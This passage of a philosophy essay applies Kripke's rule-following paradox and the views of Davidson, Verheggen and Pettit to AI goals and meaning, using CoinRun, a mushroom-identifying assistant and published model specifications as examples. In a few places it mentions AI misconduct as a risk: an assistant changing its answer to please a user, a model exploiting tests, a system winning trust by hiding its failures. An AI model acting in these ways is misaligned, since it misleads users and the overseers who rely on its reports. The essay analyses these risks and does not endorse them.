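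The better defence is that reductive theories don't give us an agreed answer either. Historical theories can imply that the two CoinRun teams' identical agents have different goals, and that an accidental duplicate of a language model lacks content. Theories based on dispositions would make no distinction in either case. We can't easily settle these disagreements by considering people, because people nearly always have the usual histories, mechanisms and dispositions together. The theories give different answers only when some of these are present without the others, and in those cases we have no independent way of knowing which answer is right.

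So we should trust what a reductive theory implies about a machine only as far as we have reason to accept the theory. Still, researchers who adopt such a theory know where to look, such as in the reward program or the weights, and can apply it consistently across systems. Someone who says only that content is a basic fact, or that our practices are in order as they stand, gives them nothing to look for. This is the most serious form of the objection for anyone who has to deal with AI systems, and it counts against both Boghossian's realism and quietism. It doesn't show that either view is false, because a true theory could be useless for this purpose. It applies less to Wright and Ginsborg, who do say what a machine would need, although we might not be able to tell whether a given machine had it.

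### Two speakers and an object

Donald Davidson's later work suggests a way to explain more about content without reducing it. He called the idea triangulation, because it involves two creatures who react to each other and to the same object. Claudine Verheggen and Olivia Sultanescu have developed triangulation into an answer to Kripke.

Suppose a small child says "apple" when there is an apple in front of her. Her response has a chain of causes, including the apple, the light it reflects and the image in her eye, and we can ask which of them she is responding to. The coin in CoinRun was likewise only one link in a chain that led to the reward. Now suppose her father sees the apple too, and each of them reacts to the other's reactions. The two causal chains meet at the apple, not inside either of their eyes, which gives us a reason to say that they are both responding to the apple.

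It isn't enough, since the apple is also a fruit and a round red thing. Also, nothing yet makes either of them wrong. If she says "apple" when she sees a wax one and he doesn't, their responses merely differ. For one of them to be mistaken, they have to treat the difference as a disagreement about the thing in front of them, which they could settle by cutting it open. Verheggen argues that nobody can have standards of correctness without being aware that they might be mistaken, and that only talking with another person about a shared world can make them aware of this.

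As a definition of meaning this would be circular, because two people who disagree about whether something is an apple already mean something by "apple". Verheggen accepts this and concludes that reduction is hopeless. She is describing what meaning requires, not what it consists in. But if she is right, someone who had never communicated with anybody would have no thoughts at all. Many people would reject that conclusion, and they can argue with her about it, which they couldn't do if she had refused to explain anything.

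Verheggen requires communication with another person, but she doesn't require the two speakers to mean the same things by their words. According to *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Sceptical Paradox* (2019), Davidson criticised the sceptic's argument for relying on a conception of meaning as rule-following.

Triangulation helps less with quaddition. A father and daughter can cut open an apple, but Maya and her teacher can't inspect a sum that nobody will ever do. Their finitely many exchanges fit quaddition as well as addition. This doesn't refute Verheggen, who offers only a necessary condition, but it does mean that triangulation better explains how people can have standards of correctness than which standards they have. *Verheggen on Davidson and Kripke on Rule-Following and Meaning* (Miller 2020) discusses triangulation's role in determining meaning.

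### Talking to a machine about a mushroom

Imagine Maya is picking mushrooms and shows one to an AI assistant through her phone's camera. The assistant says it's a chanterelle. She isn't sure and turns it over. The assistant sees thin, sharp gills and says it was wrong, because a chanterelle has blunt ridges.

Maya and the assistant are reacting to each other and to the same mushroom, and they have settled a disagreement by looking at it. But it is unclear whether the assistant thought it had been wrong about the mushroom or changed its answer only because Maya seemed unhappy with it. Wittgenstein imagined someone who is supposed to fetch a yellow flower and justifies his choice by saying that it gave him a feeling of satisfaction. In McDowell's version, the justification is that all the bystanders approve of the flower. Both justifications miss the point, because the order was to bring a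 yellow flower. An assistant trained on people's ratings might make the same mistake about mushrooms.

Maya can test for this by objecting to an answer that the mushroom plainly supports and seeing whether the assistant gives in. She can also turn over a mushroom it has misidentified, without comment, and see whether it corrects itself. If it keeps the supported answer and corrects the mistaken one, the mushroom seems to affect its answers more than her approval does. This would be good evidence of what Verheggen requires but not proof, because Verheggen doesn't define awareness of error in terms of behaviour.

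A language model that works only with text can share some objects with people too. If it helps a programmer fix a faulty program, both can run the program and see whether it still fails. *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses a different argument of Davidson's to question the idea that such models create worlds closed off from shared human experience. But a model that had only learned to predict text, and had never interacted with anyone, would seem to fail Verheggen's condition however good its sentences were. Her account therefore has consequences for new kinds of system, so the objection that non-reductionists can say nothing about them doesn't apply to her.

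The CoinRun agent fails her condition more clearly. The researchers moved the coin, but the agent never responded to them, let alone disagreed with them about where the coin was. If Verheggen is right, it had no thoughts about coins, and it could have aimed at one only if a goal can have content without thought. The mushroom assistant more plausibly means chanterelles by "chanterelle". But even if it does, we can't tell its goal from this, because an assistant that wanted to keep Maya safe and one that wanted to keep her talking could both identify her mushrooms correctly.

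## Does an AI system take part in the practices that hold people to rules?

Maya and the mushroom assistant settled a disagreement by looking at what they disagreed about. Kripke's answer to the sceptic also relies on people comparing and correcting each other's responses, but it requires much less of them than Verheggen's account does.

### Kripke's sceptical solution

A straight solution to the sceptic's problem would find the fact that makes Maya mean addition. Kripke offers what he calls a sceptical solution. He concedes that there is no such fact and argues that ordinary talk about meaning never depended on one. He asks when people are entitled to say "Maya means addition" and what use it is to them, rather than what would make it true.

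Maya may say that she means addition if she feels confident that she can go on giving the right answers. Other people may say so if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they may take it back if she starts answering "5". Kripke shows why people say such things with the example of a customer who asks a grocer for five apples and expects the grocer to count as he does, not by some strange rule that will suddenly diverge from his. When we say that someone means addition, we admit them to the group of people we trust in this way. On this view, Pettit (2023) writes in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, saying that someone follows a rule "only has the force of an honorific". It may express approval, but it doesn't imply that the person is really using a rule to control their answers.

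On this account, other people matter only to whether we may say that Maya means addition. The answer to 68 + 57 is 125 because 125 is the sum. Kripke rejects the theory that the right answer is whatever most people would say, because it only applies dispositionalism to a whole community.

Kripke says that if we think of Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our criteria to him. By the same reasoning, a machine doesn't have to take part in any practice to count as following rules. People can apply their criteria to its answers, as they do when they trust a calculator.

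The sceptical solution therefore admits machines easily, but we learn little about them from it. Researchers are entitled to say that an agent is after the coin if it has behaved like a coin-seeker so far, and they would withdraw the claim if it stopped. Someone deciding whether to use the agent in a new setting wants to know whether it will keep behaving that way. On Kripke's view, no fact about the agent's goal could help them decide, so they would have to rely on facts about its weights and training that can be stated without mentioning goals.

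### How practice could let people track a rule

Pettit thinks that people really follow rules, and that shared practices explain how. He imagines creatures much like us who don't yet follow rules, and shows how they could come to follow them in three stages.

At the start, they can respond to patterns, as many animals can. A pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors for food will also peck at new triangular doors of other colours. Pettit thinks the pigeon believes the doors are triangular, and that a simple robot that did the same would believe this too. But neither follows a rule. The property of being triangular may be represented *in* the pigeon without being represented *for* it, as something it could think about and try to get right.

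The creatures then begin to act together. To hunt an animal they call a "tigroo", they must think about a kind of animal, and each must assume that the others have the same kind in mind. Suppose two hunters disagree about whether the animal in front of them is a tigroo. At this stage, they can simply leave the disagreement unresolved. Only each hunter's own inclination to use the word determines what counts as a tigroo for that hunter, so neither can be wrong.

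This changes when they start to teach each other. A teacher and a learner assume that they are trying to recognise the same kind of animal and that both can generally do so. If they disagree, one of them must have made a mistake, perhaps because of distance, bad light or poor eyesight. They look for the cause, and the easiest way is to ask other people, since one person is more likely to be colour-blind than everyone else. They defer to the majority because its view is evidence about the animal, not because they want to fit in.

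Pettit's creatures don't have to state any of this. They only have to act as if it were true, and they can usually rely on habit. Someone may call a pepper a tomato without thinking, but if they stop to check what it is after biting into it, they were in control all along. Pettit compares this control to that of a cowboy who rides behind his cattle and intervenes only when one strays.

Alexander Miller suggested that Pettit's approach might be circular, because it might presuppose the ability it is meant to explain. It does seem more plausible that creatures could hunt together without following rules than that they could teach each other without following any. Pettit's best defence is that teachers and learners need only be disposed to treat a disagreement as a sign that something is wrong.

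### Could everyone be following the wrong rule?

A natural objection to any communal account is that the whole community might be wrong, and Pettit accepts that it might. He mentions a recent suggestion that people have evolved to be more sensitive to violet, which would explain why the colour began to appear in paintings only from the 1860s. If this is right, earlier generations missed a colour that was there. For Pettit, the majority's judgment is therefore a guide to the right answer but doesn't determine it.

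The sceptic can pose a harder case, in which every member of a community means a version of quaddition that differs from addition only for numbers nobody could ever reach. They teach their children, correct each other and apologise for mistakes just as we do. The sceptic asks what makes it true that they mean quaddition and we mean addition.

According to Pettit, what people are tracking depends on how they would respond if nothing got in the way. This is a dispositional theory with ideal conditions, but it has the advantage of not needing to list those conditions, as the usual versions do. Pettit can say that an obstacle is whatever best explains a disagreement among people who otherwise agree. This works for tigroos and tomatoes, but not for sums too large for anyone to work out, because nobody could disagree about them. Pettit also allows people to treat a property as undefined where they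 never stop disagreeing, as with borderline cases of baldness. We could say the same about unreachable sums, but then what we mean by "+" wouldn't be determinate for all numbers.

Kripke would say that there was never a fact about which function either community means, and that we call other people adders because they have agreed with us wherever we have compared answers. This reply avoids the problem only by accepting the sceptic's conclusion for communities as well as individuals.

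So a shared practice, like triangulation, is better at explaining how people can make mistakes than which of two very similar rules they follow. That is still useful for thinking about AI systems, because some may not even be able to make that kind of mistake.

### Learning from people

The CoinRun agent is much like Pettit's robot. It may have beliefs about walls and gaps, in Pettit's undemanding sense, but it has never done anything jointly with anyone. Language models are a harder case because they can discuss what makes something a triangle and accept or reject a correction.

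However, they mostly learned to do this from text, whereas Pettit's creatures learned by hunting and making things together. One reply is that the text records an enormous number of joint activities, including lessons, arguments and corrections. Models also increasingly work with people on shared tasks, such as repairing a program. But reading about other people's disagreements isn't the same as having one. Pettit imagines a pigeon trained to say "troor" whenever it sees a triangular door, and denies that it uses the sound to say anything about triangles. A model that has read about people correcting each other might likewise produce all the right phrases without using them to say anything. We can learn more from how it handles a new disagreement, as Maya did by turning over the mushroom.

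Ratings have a different weakness, because they reward agreement with the raters even when the raters are wrong. Pettit's creatures want to agree about the tigroo because they want to be right about it. Feedback from the world comes closer to rewarding a model for being right. If a program the model writes has to pass a set of tests, for example, the model can't do well just by pleasing a person, although it may learn to exploit the tests.

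People also share natural reactions to examples. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 each time but who, after reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Teaching works because such pupils are rare among people, though they may be more common among networks, as the small Qwen model showed.

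But shared reactions don't have to be innate. Training on what people write pushes a model to continue text as people would, and this works very well in ordinary conversation. It may fail in unusual cases. Two people who have never discussed such a case will often react to it alike because they are alike in so many other ways, but a model that matches people on everything in its training may have nothing further in common with them.

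### Being corrected and being answerable

Other people correct us throughout our lives, whereas a deployed model's weights are usually fixed. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* contrasts a speaker, who is answerable to an ongoing practice, with a model under test, which faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The model can't dispute a wrong answer in the benchmark.

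Fixed weights matter less than they may seem to. A man who can no longer form new memories still knows how to add, and we still treat his slips as mistakes. A model that accepts a correction can use it for the rest of the conversation, because the correction is part of its input. Developers may also use the conversation to train a later version, but that teaches the later version rather than the system that made the mistake.

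Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, hold that a community can assess whether someone has made a mistake in following a rule. If the rule is ethical, the community can punish people who break it by excluding them, for instance by taking away a doctor's licence, disbarring a lawyer or sending someone to prison. A company can withdraw an AI model, but it is unclear whether this would mean anything to the model, and we would normally blame the company for any harm it caused.

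This seems a good reason to doubt that a model can make a promise or hold an office, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can follow the rule for addition. Small children learn to count long before anyone holds them responsible for much, and we correct their counting without blaming them. A rule-follower needs to be able to treat a correction as a reason to answer differently, and it can do that without having a licence that could be taken away.

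Seo and Thorson raise a more practical problem about whose corrections count. People agree about sums but disagree about abortion, capital punishment and, during a pandemic, face masks. Many ethical rules may have no agreed community to decide whether a system is following them. If the system's raters come from one group, it may learn that group's practice well and still seem to everyone else to be breaking the rule.

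### Many copies and no public word

When a teacher corrects a pupil, the pupil is the one who should learn from it. With an AI system, it is less clear who should learn, because a popular model may be running in thousands of conversations at once and playing a different character in each. Correcting one run leaves the others as they were, while retraining the weights changes all future runs. We could count the run, the character or the underlying network as the participant in the practice. When Maya and the system disagree about a mushroom, the run is the most natural choice, because only that run has seen the mushroom and heard her objection. But a ten-minute run has little time to show that it adds reliably, so in practice we trust it because of how other runs of the same network have behaved.

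Copies of a model are also poor checks on each other, because they share all of its defects. Asking other people helps Pettit's creatures because the others probably don't share the same defect. Wittgenstein made fun of checking one copy against another when he imagined someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Agreement between AI systems is much stronger evidence when different developers built them and trained them on different data, though models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes.

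The most serious difference for the question of goals is that there may be no word for what a network has learned to pursue. People corrected Maya's use of "plus", so there is a practice she could belong to, but no one ever corrected the CoinRun agent's use of a word for its goal. Researchers can describe the goal as "go right" and correct each other's use of that phrase, but this practice gives the phrase its meaning in English without giving the agent a standard of its own. An instruction in English would supply a public standard, but the agent might still be pursuing something else.

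### What people can do with a machine but not with each other

A model's answers are in one respect much easier to investigate than a pupil's. Researchers can run the model again with the same settings and the same input except for a single word. A teacher who wonders why a child wrote 115 can ask her or set another sum, but can't put her back exactly as she was and change one thing.

This could make Pettit's search for obstacles far more precise. Suppose a model gets a long sum wrong, and researchers suspect that the tokeniser has split the numbers awkwardly. They can put spaces between the digits and try again. If the model now gets the answer right every time, they have found a cause of the mistake, whereas with a person they might only be able to guess.

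Researchers still have to decide that awkward tokens are an obstacle to adding, and not part of a different rule that the model was following correctly. Long experience with people has taught us to discount the effects of tiredness, bad light and colour-blindness. We have hardly begun to develop a similar practice for networks, though we could reasonably do so by recording which changes reliably bring a model back into agreement with us. But the practice would be ours, and the model would be mostly an object of study in it.

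### Do a model's words mean anything?

Even if a model doesn't fully take part in our practices, it uses words that already have meanings. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that the words don't keep those meanings when a model uses them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with a speaker called Sita, who mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Yet most people would say that her statement is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention helps determine what her word means here, even when her listeners have good reason to understand it differently. They extend the point to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages,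 so something has to connect a speaker's use of a word to one set of conventions, and they think the speaker's beliefs and intentions do this.

These needn't be conscious or put into words. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and one of them need only explain why she said what she did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a language model has nothing comparable. Its tokeniser may cut words into meaningless pieces, and the model converts "bat" into the same vector (list of numbers) whichever kind of bat the text is about. Training then teaches the model only which tokens tend to follow which. In their view, we treat its answers as meaningful by pretending that a competent speaker produced them, which gives the answers what they call "ersatz meaning". We can still learn from the answers, much as someone could learn from a true sentence that they read in an ant's trail in the sand.

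The argument from vectors is not convincing. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, older systems gave "bank" a single vector whether the text was about rivers or money. Transformers also start with one vector for the word, but they adjust it to fit the surrounding words, so they can treat the two uses differently. Grindrod also cites experiments in which researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors and recovered facts about grammar and about which expressions refer to the same thing, although nobody had marked these in the model's training text.

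Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper argument is that any set of vectors can be interpreted in endlessly many ways. But the same is true of any set of brain states, as Kripke's sceptic would point out. If Sita's concept can still be about flying mammals, we need to know what she has that the model lacks.

One answer is that Martha has seen bats, but she could talk about Barack Obama after hearing only a false claim about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue from a similar case that a model can refer to people it has never encountered, because its training text consists of words "with particular histories of meaningful use".

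Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, as Kripke said, a speaker must also intend to use a name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the required intention, if any, is very slight, such as a general intention to belong to the linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't.

One sceptical argument is a thought experiment about a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, and would produce the same answers. Grindrod similarly argues that a model trained on an invented language whose words refer to nothing would predict the next word just as well.

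This shows that a model's weights don't determine what its words mean, just as the weights of the small network that added modulo 113 didn't determine whether it was adding or multiplying. The model's words could still have meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the words have English meanings in our world and English* meanings in the other, because the training text came from different speakers in each world.

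Grindrod distinguishes theories of how mental states come to be about things from theories of how words and utterances do. He argues that a model that has only learned to predict text probably fails the conditions for having mental content, but that the text it produces could still be meaningful, because words can get their meaning from a language that already exists.

Grindrod also doubts that further training on people's feedback could make the difference, since models were already impressive without it. This argument was more natural in 2024, before developers relied so heavily on reinforcement learning. It is weak even apart from that change, because a small part of a system's training could connect its words to the world even if the rest produces most of its fluency.

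Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's theory of names, on which some people are producers in a practice of using a name and others are only consumers. Maya's friends are producers for "Maya", because they know her and can keep the name attached to her. Someone who has only read about her is a consumer. Grindrod thinks that language models can use names meaningfully but can't be producers. Their position is plausibly similar for words in general, since they can use our words but mostly rely on us to keep those words attached to things.

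If so, a model's sentence "I want to keep you safe" could have its ordinary English meaning even if no state of the model had that content. We could then know what the sentence meant without knowing whether the model wanted anything.

### Feedback as an upbringing

Wittgenstein describes teaching someone a rule by giving examples and expressing agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. This roughly describes how developers train chat models on feedback. Some philosophers have therefore hoped that his work could help make AI systems do what we mean.

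Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that any rule we give a machine can be interpreted in ways we wouldn't accept, and that adding more rules won't help because they need interpreting too. Their best example is the "flying wedge" in American football, in which players linked arms in a V-shape around the ball carrier and charged down the field. The wedge broke no rule, but the authorities banned it because it was dangerous and made the game dull. The rules contained nothing about rewarding skill and flair, and Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have known how much they valued these things until the wedge threatened them. If so, nobody could have written these values into the rules in advance.

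One proposal is to show a machine what we value instead of telling it. The same proposal would give the machine goals that depend on people's opinions of it, such as being trusted, so that it doesn't have to work out in isolation what honesty is. Other proposals inspired by Wittgenstein would show a system how different people carry out the same command in different settings, or tell it only whether each attempt was satisfactory, because an explanation could itself be misunderstood.

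Examples help, and a few training levels with the coin moved did more for the CoinRun agent than any description of a coin could have. But Wittgenstein's point about rules also applies to examples, since any finite series of them can be continued in more than one way. "Being trusted" is also an ambiguous goal. A machine can gain trust by being reliable or by hiding its failures, and people who can't tell the difference will rate it the same either way.

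On McDowell's view, Badea and Artus would be making the mistake that Wittgenstein diagnosed, because they assume that following a rule always means interpreting it. Their worry remains, though, because we still have to ask whether training has given a machine the ordinary understanding that lets people follow a rule without interpreting it, and a record of satisfactory answers can't guarantee that it has.

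This training is partly an induction into a practice, because approval and rejection shape what a system treats as the next step. But a child who joins a practice eventually corrects other people, argues about hard cases and teaches someone else. Although a model can also produce corrections, the feedback during training mostly goes from rater to model. A rater who is wrong about a mushroom still changes the model, and the model has no standing to make the rater reconsider.

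### Rules written for models

AI companies now publish long documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. These documents are a good test of how far words and examples can determine what a rule requires.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, although it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. One of its reasons for preferring judgement sounds like a lesson from CoinRun. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest. The model might learn to protect itself from blame instead of caring for the person, since the same training would fit either aim.

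Anthropic also recognises that its text will sometimes be unclear. It asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's stated reasons and its broader intentions. A good judge might follow similar advice. But the advice is itself an instruction, and two careful readers may disagree about which interpretation is most coherent.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, which sets whose instructions a model should follow when the company, a developer and a user want different things. It too tells models to consider the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and it illustrates many of its principles with examples of better and worse answers. Both companies have in effect accepted that a rule needs examples and a purpose.

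Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues tested how well such documents settle hard cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of them.

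That figure alone doesn't show that any document is unclear, because the four companies want their models to behave differently. But the researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where the twelve models had disagreed strongly. The researchers then asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the specification. Given the same text and answers, the judges reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

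These cases were designed to be hard, and the models have since been replaced. Human judges also split over hard cases, and no one concludes from this that there is no law. When judges disagree, a higher court decides, later courts follow its decision, and a legislature can change the law if the result is bad. Companies have begun to do something similar by revising their documents and training new models on the revised versions, but nearly all the people who settle what a rule requires are on the company's side.

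Anthropic says it also asks Claude models for comments on the constitution. This looks more like taking part, since a model that objects to a rule might get it changed. But Anthropic has trained those models on earlier versions of the same ideas, so it is hard to know how independent their approval is.
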